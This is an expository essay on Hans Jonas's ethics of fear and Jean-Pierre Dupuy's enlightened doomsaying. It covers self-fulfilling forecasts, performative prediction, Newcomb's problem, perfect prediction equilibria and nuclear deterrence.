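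Dinneen answers that the passages on tyranny themselves use the heuristics of fear. On his reading, Jonas describes a tyranny so that people will choose austerity freely, before an emergency makes force necessary. Jonas did hope that the grim truth might inspire many people without the need for a lie. But he also listed tyranny's advantages, which a writer who only wanted to frighten his readers would be unlikely to do, and he said he wanted a solution "freely if possible, compelled if necessary".

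Jonas's 1972 lecture supplies a better argument against rule by an informed elite. He wrote that modern technology confronts people with choices that require supreme wisdom, which human beings do not possess. A committee of experts would therefore lack that wisdom just as voters do, and voters would find the committee harder to replace than elected leaders.

### The case for hope

Jonas's German title, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* ("the principle of responsibility"), echoes *Das Prinzip Hoffnung* ("the principle of hope") by the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch. Bloch thought a genuine humanity did not exist yet, and he hoped technology would remove drudgery until everyone's job was also a hobby. For someone who shares that hope, an ethics of fear protects people as they are but hinders them from becoming what they could be.

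Jonas replied that Bloch's utopia was physically impossible. Giving the whole world the living standards of rich countries would exhaust fossil fuels, and the heat from nuclear power would disturb the climate. Cheap solar power has since weakened this argument. He also thought the utopia would be bad for the people in it, because a hobby that becomes a duty is no longer spontaneous, the state would have to supervise it, and everyone would know that the work did not really matter. Jonas also denied that genuine humanity was still to come, since people had always been genuinely human, in their wretchedness as well as their greatness.

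Jonas admitted that preferring fear to hope is one-sided, but defended it with Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault one is more likely to commit. He thought modern societies were too hopeful about technology. But a reader who already despairs about the climate would have to lean towards hope under the same advice.

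## How can a catastrophe be fated and still be averted?

Dupuy's answer starts from two pictures of time. In the ordinary one, which he calls occurring time (*temps de l'histoire*), the past is fixed and the future branches, so people choose among several possible futures when they act. Projected time (*temps du projet*) forms a loop in which the future is fixed, people anticipate it, and their reaction brings it about. But a fixed future seems to leave people no way to avoid a catastrophe.

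### Why prevention needs a branching future

Suppose a night watchman in a paint factory smells gas and closes a valve. In occurring time, he has prevented an explosion. For Dupuy, it will always be true that the explosion could have happened. If that weren't true, the watchman couldn't claim to have done anything useful.

Dupuy can't make this claim in projected time, where an event that never happens is impossible. If the factory is still standing in the morning, it could not have exploded that night, so closing the valve prevented nothing. He accepts this and writes that in projected time prudence "can never take the form of prevention", so people who live in it need some other reason to close the valve.

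Around 300 BC, the Greek logician Diodorus Cronus defended the view that only actual events are possible. He argued that three plausible claims cannot all be true: that every truth about the past is necessary, that nothing impossible follows from something possible, and that some things are possible although they neither are nor ever will be true. He rejected the last claim. Dupuy says he had to find a new solution to this "Master Argument" to work out projected time, and he too excludes possibilities that never become actual.

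Guggenberger (2017), in *Enlightened Doomsaying*, describes projected time as looking back from after the catastrophe, when people will inevitably ask, "What could we have done to prevent this situation?" This is an easy slip back into the ordinary picture. The question belongs to occurring time, because in projected time the answer is always "nothing".

### Jonah and the judge

In the Bible, God orders the prophet Jonah to tell the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. Jonah runs away but later delivers the message. The people repent, and God spares them. According to *Diabolical Diagramming* (Shores, 2022), which compares Dupuy with the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, Dupuy's explanation is that Jonah fled because he foresaw that the people would repent and that this would make him a false prophet.

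Jonah told Nineveh it would be destroyed in forty days and mentioned no conditions. In occurring time, he could easily defend himself by saying he was only warning people what would happen if they carried on as before, but that doesn't match what he told them. Dupuy thinks the unconditional prophecy is what moves people, and he wants Jonah to be able to keep it without having said something false.

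The killer judge, who kills people for crimes they never commit, raises the same problem with worse consequences. In occurring time, he has punished each victim for something that was only one of several possibilities. In projected time, a crime that never happens was impossible, so there was nothing to punish. Dupuy traces the paradox to a loop between prediction and event that fails to close, because acting on the prediction prevents the event.

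### A plan that makes itself true

The loop between forecast and reaction does close in Pierre Massé's system of French economic planning. Suppose the planners consider announcing that the country will build 1.5 million cars in five years' time. The steelmakers tell them that if this figure were announced, they would expand enough for only 1.3 million. The planners then try 1.2 million, and the steelmakers say they would expand enough for exactly that number. That figure is a fixed point, so the planners can safely publish it.

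Dupuy calls anyone who looks for such a point a prophet, in a secular and technical sense. By this definition modern societies are full of prophets, who forecast inflation, election results and the next day's traffic. People who hear these forecasts know that their own actions will produce the future described, and hardly anyone finds this strange.

Dupuy then tries to adapt the planners' aim to a disaster. The doomsayer needs an image of the future "sufficiently catastrophic to be repulsive" and credible enough to make people block it. Dupuy points out that this is self-contradictory, since a future that people succeed in blocking was never their future. The catastrophe therefore can't be the fixed point, because foreseeing it would lead people to prevent it.

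His solution is to add the words "barring an accident". The image of the future must lead people to block the catastrophe, except with a small weight that he calls ε. Because the deterrent fails with weight ε, the catastrophe stays in the future, where people can react to it, and so the deterrent works with weight 1 − ε. Dupuy stresses that this fails if ε is zero, because a perfect deterrent would leave no catastrophe in the future to deter anyone.

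### What a truthful forecaster can announce

The following example is this reference's own, not Dupuy's. Dupuy rejects treating ε as an ordinary probability, but the example does so to test how much of his argument needs more than that. Let *p* be the chance of disaster that a forecaster announces, and let *r*(*p*) be the chance of disaster after people have reacted to the announcement. The announcement is true if *r*(*p*) = *p*.

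Suppose that the disaster is certain if nobody gives a warning, and that any warning, however mild, makes people protect themselves completely. Then *r*(0) = 1, and *r*(*p*) = 0 for every *p* above zero. Like Jonah, the forecaster can't make a true forecast, because people remove any danger he announces, and the disaster follows if he announces none.

If the protection fails one time in a hundred, *r*(*p*) is 0.01 for every *p* above zero, and *r*(0) is still 1. The forecaster can now truthfully announce only a chance of 0.01. The same reasoning works for any accident rate above zero, however small, but not for zero. Dupuy noticed this discontinuity, and it appears here without any change in the nature of time.

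However, the example assumes that people will protect themselves fully against a risk of 1%. Dupuy thinks that people ignore dangers that seem merely possible. Suppose they ignore every warning short of certainty, so that *r*(*p*) = 1 for every *p* below 1, and *r*(1) = 0.01. If a forecaster announces a 99% chance of disaster, nobody acts and the disaster comes, so the forecast is nearly right. Announcing that the disaster is certain would save people 99 times in a hundred, but the forecast would then be wrong. If people are as Dupuy describes them, adding an accident does not give Noah a probability that is both true and effective.

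Real populations are probably more mixed. Suppose some people act at the first hint of danger, others only when disaster is almost certain, and the rest are spread evenly in between, so that announcing a probability *p* leads a share *p* of the population to act. If the risk falls steadily from 1 when nobody acts to 0.01 when everyone does, then *r*(*p*) = 1 − 0.99*p*. The announcement is true when *r*(*p*) = *p*, which gives *p* = 1/1.99, or about 0.50. But then half the population ignores it, and the disaster is as likely as not. If the forecaster falsely announced that disaster was certain, everyone would act and the risk would fall to 1%, so a Noah who cared more about his neighbours than about being right would make the false announcement.

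### The proofs of 1954

A true announcement exists in the mixed population because *r*(*p*) is continuous, meaning it changes without jumps. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that continuity guarantees a true announcement if the outcome stays within fixed limits. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, had argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts were impossible because people's reactions would invalidate them.

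Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the proof with a drawing. The announcement runs along the bottom of a square and the outcome up the side, so the two are equal on the diagonal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge must cross or touch the diagonal, unless the pencil lifts or leaves the square. Wherever the line meets the diagonal, a forecast comes true after publication. A population allows no such forecast only if its line, *r*(*p*), jumps over the diagonal.

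The proof shows that a true forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know exactly how people will react, including how far they will believe him. Massé's planners could ask the firms, but a prophet of doom cannot ask people how they would react to a prophecy without revealing it, and he may have only one chance. In more realistic economies, even continuity may not guarantee that a true forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that under uncertainty a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

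Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers trying to avoid a traffic jam are hermits. Massé's steelmakers were trackers, since each had reason to expand if the others did. Noah needs hermits, who will help build the ark because they expect nobody else to. This difference, which has nothing to do with metaphysics, makes his task harder than the planners'.

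### Forecasts by machine

Since 2020, computer scientists have studied the same problem as "performative prediction". For example, when a video site's model predicts that a visitor will like a film, the site displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers fit a model to data and using the model then changes the data.

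Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster does not need continuity if he chooses among announcements at random. For the population that any warning protects completely, a forecaster facing 101 similar dangers could announce a 1% chance of disaster a hundred times and no danger once. His forecasts add up to one expected disaster, and one happens, after the false all-clear. He is right on average only because he failed to warn people once. Perdomo warns that accurate forecasts of this sort can be useless. In his example, the forecaster always announces a chance of about one half, which gives people no information about what will happen. A forecaster also cannot be right on average about an event that happens only once.

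Rewarding forecasters for accuracy may not even lead them to seek a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best score is almost never a fixed point. A forecaster can often do better by steering people towards an outcome that is easier to predict.

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) suggest a simpler way out of what they call the prophet's dilemma. In their example, officials order social distancing if a forecaster puts the chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak above one half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which otherwise always comes, so no single forecast is true. The forecaster can instead announce that there will be many infections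 without distancing and few with it. Both statements are true, and the officials order distancing.

This is an ordinary warning in occurring time, of the kind Jonah could have given. The example assumes that the officials will act on a conditional warning. Dupuy doubts this, though he would not object to the mathematics.

### Is ε more than a small risk?

Because of his doubt, Dupuy can't treat ε as an ordinary probability. If people hear that there is a 1% chance of a flood, they picture two possible futures and count on the one without the flood. He therefore says the fixed future contains both the catastrophe and its absence, much as a particle in quantum mechanics can be in a superposition of two states. The catastrophe is already written into the future, but as an accident, "rather like a slip of the pen".

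Physicists have experimental reasons to distinguish a superposition from ignorance about which state a particle is in. Electrons passing through two slits, for example, produce a pattern they would not produce if each had gone through one slit or the other. Dupuy describes no observation that would distinguish a superposed flood from a 1% chance of one. An engineer deciding how high to build a dike could treat the two the same way.

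In the introduction to *The War That Must Not Occur*, Dupuy gives a psychological reason for the distinction. If a catastrophe is merely possible, he writes, its non-occurrence is "equally possible", so people will not have enough reason to delay it. But two outcomes can both be possible without being equally likely, and the less likely one can still matter more, as when people insure their houses against fires they do not expect.

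Ordinary probability can make sense of a disaster that is bound to happen. If a town faces a 1% chance of flooding every year, the chance of at least one flood is about 63% over a century and more than 99% over five centuries. The mayor can fairly say that a flood will come, without saying when. But if the town keeps improving its dikes and halves the risk every year, the chance that it will ever flood stays below 2%, and the mayor can no longer call the flood inevitable. Dupuy holds both that the catastrophe is necessary and that people may be able to postpone it for ever (*ad vitam aeternam*).

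### A truth that expires

Dupuy reconciles the two by letting the truth of a prophecy change with time. Shores reconstructs the idea with three moments: the prophecy, the catastrophe and a later point from which people look back. For example, Noah might announce on Monday that the flood will necessarily have happened by Friday. If no flood has come by Friday, his statement is false from then on. But on Dupuy's account it was true on Monday, because the truth of a statement about what must or can happen depends on when someone makes it.

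Dupuy connects this with the way people think about tragedies. When Oedipus kills his father at a crossroads, the killing looks like both an accident and fate. Such an event may still not happen until the moment it does, but once it has happened, it has always been necessary.

Some statements do change in this way. "The flood can still be stopped" may be true on Monday and false on Friday, because people have fewer options by then. But Noah is predicting what will have happened by Friday, and if the streets are dry, most people would say that he was wrong on Monday, however good his reasons were. Dupuy avoids a contradiction, since the prophecy is never both true and false at once. But anyone who has understood his rule knows on Monday that a true prophecy of a flood need not lead to a flood, so they have no more reason to be afraid than if Noah had given them an ordinary warning.

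Shores lists other questions that the account leaves open. One is whether Noah announces a new flood for the following week if Friday passes safely. After a year of this, the town would have a list of predicted floods and a record of dry weeks, which look a lot like a branching tree. It is also unclear how people's actions can cause a future that would have been the same whatever they did. Dupuy replies, using a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, that if they had acted differently, the past would have been different instead. Shores also asks why someone who fully accepted projected time would not choose a future without the catastrophe as the fixed point.

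For convenience, Shores sketches a simpler version of the doctrine, in which the catastrophe is certain but has no date and people keep pushing it back. An essay in The Philosophical Salon gives a similar reading of Dupuy, in which nuclear war or ecological breakdown is a "fixed point" that people may postpone indefinitely. This reading conflicts with Dupuy's 2005 paper, in which the catastrophe can't be the fixed point. However, if Jonah had left out the forty days, his prophecy would have come true, because Nineveh fell in 612 BC. But no number of safe years could then have proved him wrong, and the people of Nineveh would have had less reason to start fasting immediately.

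### Useful rather than true

Dupuy asks people to accept projected time because it is useful, not because it is true. In a 2013 talk at Stanford, which Shores quotes, he said that a metaphysics should be consistent and "not true, but useful" for the problem at hand. He appealed to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought people choose one geometry over another because it is more convenient.

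Poincaré's case is different. A surveyor who changes geometry need not change his mind about what his instruments will read, because two geometries can fit the same measurements if physicists adjust their other laws. Someone who moves from occurring time to projected time has to change his mind about whether the watchman prevented an explosion. A geometry also works whether or not the surveyor believes in it, but projected time is supposed to help people who know about a danger and don't believe it will happen. A person who adopts projected time only because it is useful resembles a man who sets his watch ten minutes fast so that he won't miss his train, hurries for a few days, and then starts subtracting the ten minutes.

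The idea's usefulness also depends on who adopts it. Dupuy says people must coordinate around a shared image of the future. Massé's firms stood to gain by doing so. Shores objects that companies and politicians who profit from fossil fuels would lose by joining in, and that ordinary people who see how powerful these opponents are may give up.

Believing in the catastrophe may also lead people to save only themselves. Shores retells a story by the writer Douglas Rushkoff, whom five wealthy men had invited to talk about the future of technology. One of them was building an underground bunker, and the group spent an hour discussing how to control their guards once money became worthless. Their apparent belief in the catastrophe led them to plan their own escape.

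Shores concludes that people fighting a stronger opponent may do better with a branching picture of time, in which the outcome is still undecided. If usefulness is the standard, Dupuy can't reject this conclusion on metaphysical grounds. He would need evidence that people who regard a disaster as fated do more to stop it than people who think they still have a chance.

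## Can the past depend on what we do now?

Dupuy holds that if people in projected time had acted differently, the past would have been different, though he does not mean that anyone can alter the past. He developed the idea using Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in the early 1960s and the philosopher Robert Nozick analysed in print in 1969.

### One box or two?

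You face two boxes. A transparent one contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone, or both. Some time ago, a predictor forecast your choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that one, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. In Fourny's (2019) version, in *Contingent free choice*, she has already played with a thousand people, some of whom took one box and some two, and she was right about all of them.

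| | She expected one box | She expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already made her prediction and fixed the contents of the opaque box. If that box contains *x* dollars, taking it alone gives you *x* and taking both gives you *x* + 1,000. A friend who could see inside it would advise you to take both, whatever she saw. Most game theorists reason this way, as Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) note in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*.

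The case for taking one box is that people who take one become millionaires, while people who take both leave with $1,000. The predictor need not be perfect. If she is right with probability *p*, whichever choice you make, you can expect 1,000,000*p* dollars from taking one box and 1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*), or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*, from taking both. Taking one is better on average when *p* is above 0.5005. In *The philosopher's paradox*, the predictor is a game-show character called Cassandra who is right 99% of the time, so one box is worth $990,000 on average and two are worth $11,000. The same paper lists Michael Dummett, Huw Price and Wolfgang Spohn among the philosophers who would take one box.

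These sums are conditional expectations, which measure how well a person can expect to do, given that she makes a certain choice. Evidential decision theorists recommend the choice with the highest one. Causal decision theorists object that a choice can be evidence that there is money in the box without putting any there, and they recommend choosing by what the choice would cause. Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that the two sides assume different relations between the choice and the prediction. On this view, they are solving different problems, and the story does not specify which one.

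A medical example shows why many people distrust the evidential answer. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both a taste for smoking and lung cancer. If he had been right, giving up cigarettes would have been a sign that you lacked the gene, but it would not have protected you. In *Temps et rationalité*, Dupuy (1994) compared this case with a paradox in Max Weber's account of the Calvinists, who worked hard to live as the saved would even though they believed that God had already decided whom to save. Dupuy wrote that in both cases the person acts as if she had power over the past and observes herself as if from outside, but he defended such reasoning as rational.

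The two cases seem to differ in an important way, because God might have foreseen how a Calvinist would live and taken it into account, while a gene does not respond to anything a smoker will decide. To defend the Calvinist without also defending the smoker, Dupuy needs a connection between present and past that is stronger than correlation but weaker than causation.

### Dependence without causation

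In *Two Temporalities, Two Rationalities* (1992), his paper on Newcomb's problem, Dupuy found this connection in counterfactual dependence. B depends counterfactually on A if B would have been different had A been different. This is often because A causes B, but not always. Corry Shores, writing in Ankara, gives an everyday example in *Diabolical Diagramming*. If he were in New York now, he could not have been in Ankara a second ago, because nobody can travel that fast. His location a second ago therefore depends counterfactually on his location now, although his location now did not cause the earlier one.

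The philosopher David Lewis called statements of this kind backtracking counterfactuals. On his account, you work out what would have happened if you had chosen differently by considering the possible world most like ours in which you did. Fourny uses this account to show where people disagree about the boxes. Someone who takes both thinks that in that world the contents are the same and the predictor is wrong, while someone who takes one thinks the predictor is still right and the contents are different. Her record doesn't settle the disagreement, because it shows that she was right about a thousand people but not what she would have predicted if any of them had chosen differently.

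Dupuy takes much of his answer from the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who wanted to show that people can be free even if God knows what they will do. In *On Ockham's Way Out* (1986), Plantinga imagined that a colony of ants had moved into Paul's garden last Saturday. God wants the colony to survive, and it would not survive if Paul mowed his lawn this afternoon. God knows that Paul won't mow. If Paul were going to mow, God would have known and kept the ants away. Paul is free to mow, and if he did, the ants would never have come. Dupuy wants Newcomb's predictor to be like Plantinga's God, who is right about what Paul will do and would also have been right if Paul had done something else. Dupuy calls this "essential prediction".

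Causal decision theorists would object here that a free choice can break the connection with whatever came before, as pushing a barometer's needle does. When the needle points to "storm", the air pressure has usually fallen, and if the needle were pointing somewhere else, the pressure would probably have been different. But if you push the needle with your finger, you don't change the weather. The Ankara example does not answer this objection. Shores cannot break the connection between his present and earlier locations, because no available means of transport is fast enough, but someone standing in front of two boxes can change her mind in a second.

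### Holding the future fixed

People who deliberate in projected time hold the future fixed and consider how the past would vary with their choices. Dupuy's example of a fixed future is Oedipus. An oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father and marry his mother, so his parents have him abandoned as a baby. Because he grows up elsewhere, he does not recognize his father when they meet on the road, and he kills him. His parents' attempt to avoid the prophecy helps to fulfill it. But the killing was fated, so it would have happened some other way if they had kept him at home. It therefore does not depend counterfactually on what they did.

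Oedipus is an imperfect model for someone choosing between boxes. No choice of his would have changed what the oracle said, but a person who takes one box thinks that a different choice would have changed the forecast. She reasons more like Massé's planners when they looked for a fixed point. She imagines a possible future, treats it as fixed, and asks whether people who foresaw it would still bring it about. If they would not, she rules it out. In *Philosophical Foundations of a New Concept of Equilibrium in the Social Sciences* (2000), Dupuy applied this test to games and called a future that passes it a projected equilibrium.

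### Peter and Mary

A small game makes the test exact. Suppose Peter can send Mary some goods before she pays. If he keeps them, both get 0. If he sends them and she pays, both get 1. If he sends them and she does not pay, she gets 2 and he loses 1.

Game theorists usually solve such a game by backward induction, starting with the last decision. If Mary has the goods, she gets 2 by not paying and 1 by paying, so she will not pay. Peter can work this out, and he would rather have 0 than −1, so he keeps the goods. The result is (0, 0), although both would have preferred (1, 1).

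Now suppose Peter and Mary predict each other perfectly, and would have done so whatever either had chosen. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy look for an outcome that can still happen when both players know in advance that it will.

If that outcome were (−1, 2), Peter would know that he was going to lose 1 by sending the goods, so he would keep them. The outcome would then be (0, 0), which is a contradiction, so both players can rule out (−1, 2). Fourny and colleagues compare the contradiction to the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller kills his grandfather and so is never born to make the journey.

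This leaves (0, 0) and (1, 1). Peter now knows that if he sends the goods, Mary will pay. He prefers 1 to 0, so he sends them, and she pays. Knowing in advance that the result will be (1, 1) gives neither of them a reason to avoid it, so the prediction comes true. Fourny and colleagues call this solution the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium.

Peter's option of keeping the goods helps to rule out (−1, 2) even though he never uses it. The argument requires only that he would have used it if he had foreseen that Mary would not pay.

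The same reasoning works in longer games. A referee puts dollars on a table one at a time, and Peter and Mary take turns choosing whether to take the pot, which ends the game, or leave it to grow. In the version that Fourny and colleagues use, the player who does not take the pot also gets something, an amount that increases as the game goes on. By backward induction, Peter takes the first dollar. Under perfect prediction, Mary cannot take the pot when it reaches two dollars, because Peter would have foreseen this and taken one. She cannot take it at four either, because he would have taken three. If the referee has five dollars, Peter therefore takes all five.

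This game also raises a difficulty for backward induction. Peter takes the first dollar because of what Mary would do if there were two on the table. But there would be two only if he had left the first, which a rational Peter supposedly never does. If Mary saw him leave it, why should she expect him to be rational from then on? The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that backward induction follows from common knowledge of rationality, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker disputed this. Joseph Halpern showed in 2001 that both were right, because they meant different things by saying that a player would be rational if she reached a given point. Dupuy had argued in 1994 that the difficulty was a Newcomb problem. Fourny and colleagues avoid the difficulty by making no claims about what players would do at points the game never reaches.

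### What Fourny and colleagues proved

Dupuy conjectured in 2000 that a projected equilibrium would exist, be unique, and be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. Fourny and colleagues proved all three properties for finite games without chance moves, in which players move in turn, see every earlier move, and never value two outcomes equally. A player can still do worse in their equilibrium than under backward induction.

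The results are weaker when players choose at the same time. Fourny (2017) studied such games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*. In this dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting guarantees a player at least 1, so no player who knows the outcome in advance will accept 0. This rules out both outcomes in which only one player defects. Cooperating then guarantees 2, which rules out mutual defection, so both cooperate. In the acknowledgements of *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (2018), Fourny credits Dupuy with seeing in the 1990s the link between this dilemma and Newcomb's problem, though Lewis had published on it in 1979.

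Sometimes, however, the procedure rules out every outcome. Suppose Peter and Mary want to spend the evening together but cannot contact each other. Peter would prefer to meet at a concert and Mary at a film, but both would rather be together at the other's choice than alone at their own. The procedure first rules out the outcomes in which they miss each other. If they then know that they will meet at the concert, Mary can reason that if she had gone to the film, Peter would have foreseen it and gone there too. She would have preferred that, so they cannot both know that they will meet at the concert. Peter can rule out the film in the same way. Fourny tested 12 million games in which each player had three options, and only about 9 million had an equilibrium of this kind. In *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*, Fourny (2019) extended the procedure to games in which players see some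 earlier moves but not others, and showed that these games have at most one such equilibrium.

Fourny has since applied the idea to physics. Physicists who rule out certain deterministic accounts of quantum experiments assume that experimenters choose what to measure independently of everything they could not have affected. In *Extending quantum theory with AI-assisted deterministic game theory*, Pauschitz, Moseley and Fourny (2026) drop that assumption and treat an experiment as a game between the observers and the universe. They emphasize that the resulting dependence is counterfactual and that nothing travels back in time. They trained a neural network to find payoffs for a standard experiment on a pair of linked particles, and the game then closely reproduced the frequencies that quantum theory predicts. Because they fitted the payoffs to those same frequencies, the match shows that such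 a model is possible, but not that particles, let alone people, behave this way.

### When Mary's turn comes

A causal decision theorist will object that the argument fails once Mary has the goods. Peter has already sent them, and nothing she does now can change that. She gets 2 if she keeps her money and 1 if she pays. Even if she had promised to pay, she would have no reason to keep the promise, so Peter should not have believed it.

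Dupuy replies that Mary cannot treat Peter's decision as independent of hers. If she were going to keep her money, he would have foreseen it, and she would not have the goods. In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, she therefore rejects keeping the money as inconsistent with having the goods. Dupuy turned this reasoning into a moral rule, which Fourny quotes: people should never do something they could not have done if others had anticipated it. Mary would break this rule by keeping her money, because Peter would not have given her the goods if he had anticipated it.

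The causal decision theorist can answer that Mary does have the goods. If perfect prediction holds, she can infer from this that she will pay, but it does not give her a reason to. If she keeps her money, she will not change the past, only show that Peter's prediction was wrong. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel made a similar point about Newcomb's problem, arguing that the person choosing cannot rule out in advance that she is able to falsify the prediction, as Weber (2016) recounts in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*.

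Dupuy can correctly reply that Mary would then no longer be playing the game he described. Anyone who assumes that Peter is right about Mary, and would have been right whatever she did, has to accept (1, 1). The causal decision theorist asks why Mary should keep assuming this when she would gain by proving it false. Fourny and colleagues say that both ways of reasoning are rational, given different assumptions about the past. This describes the two theories fairly, but it leaves open which assumption Mary should make.

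Dupuy also argued in 2000 that the players need only believe that they are perfect predictors. Fourny suggests that this may describe some honest people, who believe that others can easily tell what they intend and so are less likely to betray anyone. But both players have to hold the belief. If Peter holds it and Mary does not, he sends the goods and loses 1.

A causal decision theorist could accept another defence of Mary's choice. Fourny suggests imagining that the person choosing cannot tell whether she is making the real decision or is in a simulation run by the predictor. If Mary might be in Peter's simulation, her refusal to pay there could cause the real Peter to keep the goods. Her choice would then affect his through ordinary causation, and the defence would not need the past to depend on the future.

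### A predictor who can be wrong

Newcomb's problem suggests that the argument holds even when prediction is very poor, since taking one box has the higher conditional expectation at any accuracy above 50.05%. Weber also finds a threshold, based on how likely the chooser thinks it is that the predictor in effect moves after her. With the usual amounts, a chance of just over one in a thousand would be enough to justify taking one box, because one thousandth of $1,000,000 is the $1,000 she gives up. A causal decision theorist can agree, because a predictor who moves second can respond to the choice.

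Paying is harder to justify in Peter and Mary's game, because Mary sees what Peter has done before she chooses. Suppose he reads her intentions correctly 90% of the time, and sends the goods only when he expects her to pay. If she intends to pay, he sends them nine times in ten and she gets 0.9 on average. If she intends to keep her money, he sends them by mistake one time in ten and she gets 0.2. She therefore does better to be someone who pays, as long as Peter's accuracy is above two thirds. But once she has the goods, she gets 2 for certain if she keeps her money and 1 if she pays, so even an evidential decision theorist would advise her not to pay. Because Peter makes mistakes, she can have the goods and refuse to pay for them without contradiction.

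The same is true if Peter is right 99.9% of the time. The argument that rules out (−1, 2) is a proof by contradiction, and the contradiction disappears as soon as he can make a mistake. Fourny conjectures that results change in a similarly sudden way between players who are fully transparent to one another and players who are only partly transparent. With an imperfect predictor, Mary still has a reason to become trustworthy before Peter decides, for example by signing a contract or building a reputation, as people do every day without the concept of projected time.

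This is a difficulty for enlightened doomsaying, because every warning of catastrophe is an imperfect prediction. Newcomb's predictor has been right a thousand times out of a thousand, but no one has a track record of predicting the end of civilization. The accident that Dupuy adds to his warnings also looks very much like a chance move, and the proof by Fourny and colleagues does not cover games with chance moves.

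Treating a forecast as certain can also be expensive when the forecast is bad. In *Equilibria in multiagent online problems with predictions*, Istrate, Bonchiş and Bogdan (2024) model people who can rent equipment by the day or pool their money to buy a licence for everyone. Each person has a forecast of how long they will need the equipment. If they know what the others will pledge, following the forecast is the best strategy when it is perfect, but when it is as bad as possible, there is no limit to how much more they may pay than they would have with hindsight. The researchers propose a strategy that lets people choose how far to trust the forecast, giving up some of the benefit of a good one for protection against a bad one. A town deciding how much to spend preparing for a predicted flood could reason similarly.

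People who hear a warning of catastrophe are usually in Peter's position. They act before the harm is done, so they can choose something else if they foresee it. Peter can keep his goods if he expects Mary not to pay, and he needs no new theory of time to do that. Mary does need one, because she has to convince him in advance that she will later act against her own interest. A government that threatens nuclear retaliation has the same problem making its threat believable as Mary has with her promise.

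## Does nuclear deterrence work by making war seem fated?

Dupuy modeled enlightened doomsaying on nuclear war. A threat of retaliation has the same weakness as Mary's promise. He thinks it can still deter an enemy, but only if both sides see nuclear war as their destiny.

### A threat nobody should carry out

Two countries are in a state of mutual assured destruction, or MAD, when each could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack. The United States and the Soviet Union reached this state in the 1960s, partly by putting missiles in submarines that an enemy could not find. Whichever side struck first would itself be destroyed, so in theory neither would strike. Dupuy notes that deterrence in its pure form also requires each side to give up defending itself. A country without a missile shield reassures its enemy, because it could not start a war and survive the retaliation.

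A country that threatens to retaliate may have no reason to do so once it has been attacked. Suppose country A can attack country B or leave it alone. If A leaves B alone, both get 0. If A attacks, B can give in or retaliate. If B gives in, A gains 1 and B loses 50. If B retaliates, the war destroys both countries and each loses 100. Once A has attacked, B does better to give in, since losing 50 is better than losing 100. A can work this out by backward induction, so it attacks despite B's threats.

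Dupuy (2021) adds a second difficulty in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*. Courts deter theft partly because some people steal anyway and everyone sees what happens to them. Nobody has seen how a nuclear power responds to a nuclear attack, and a first demonstration would already be the catastrophe that deterrence is meant to prevent. Yet people assume that ordinary deterrence works some of the time and nuclear deterrence almost always, as a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2013) observed.

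In a letter to Inference Review replying to an essay by Dupuy, one critic denied that there is any paradox here, arguing that governments are no more rational about war than people who know what they should eat and order the crème brûlée anyway. On this view, an enraged president might well retaliate even with nothing to gain, so his enemies have reason to fear him. But the rage that makes his threat believable could also lead him to start a war.

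### Chance, intention and capacity

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling still assumed that leaders are rational, but he described a different kind of threat, a "threat that leaves something to chance". B threatens only to do something that might lead to nuclear war, such as sending its fleet into the disputed waters. If this creates a chance *q* of all-out war, A's expected payoff from attacking is (1 − *q*) − 100*q*, which is negative whenever *q* is above 1/101, or just under 1%. B would never choose a war that made it another 50 points worse off, but a 1% chance of one lowers its expected payoff by only half a point, and it may accept that to get its territory back.

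Schelling thought leaders could lose control of events through accidents, loss of self-control or loss of control over others. According to a roundtable at RJISSF, an online forum for security studies, Pauly and McDermott reply that all of these still leave room for human choice. A frightened president who loses his temper and gives an order has still made a choice. If they are right, *q* depends heavily on who is in office.

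The philosopher Gregory Kavka showed in 1983 why a leader can't just decide to mean what he threatens. In his puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. The money will be in your account by morning, and you can keep it without drinking the toxin. But you know tonight that you will have no reason to drink it tomorrow, so it seems you can't sincerely intend to. A rational president who wants to intend retaliation has the same problem. He could make himself vengeful, or build a machine that retaliates automatically, but either would make it harder to stop a war that began by mistake.

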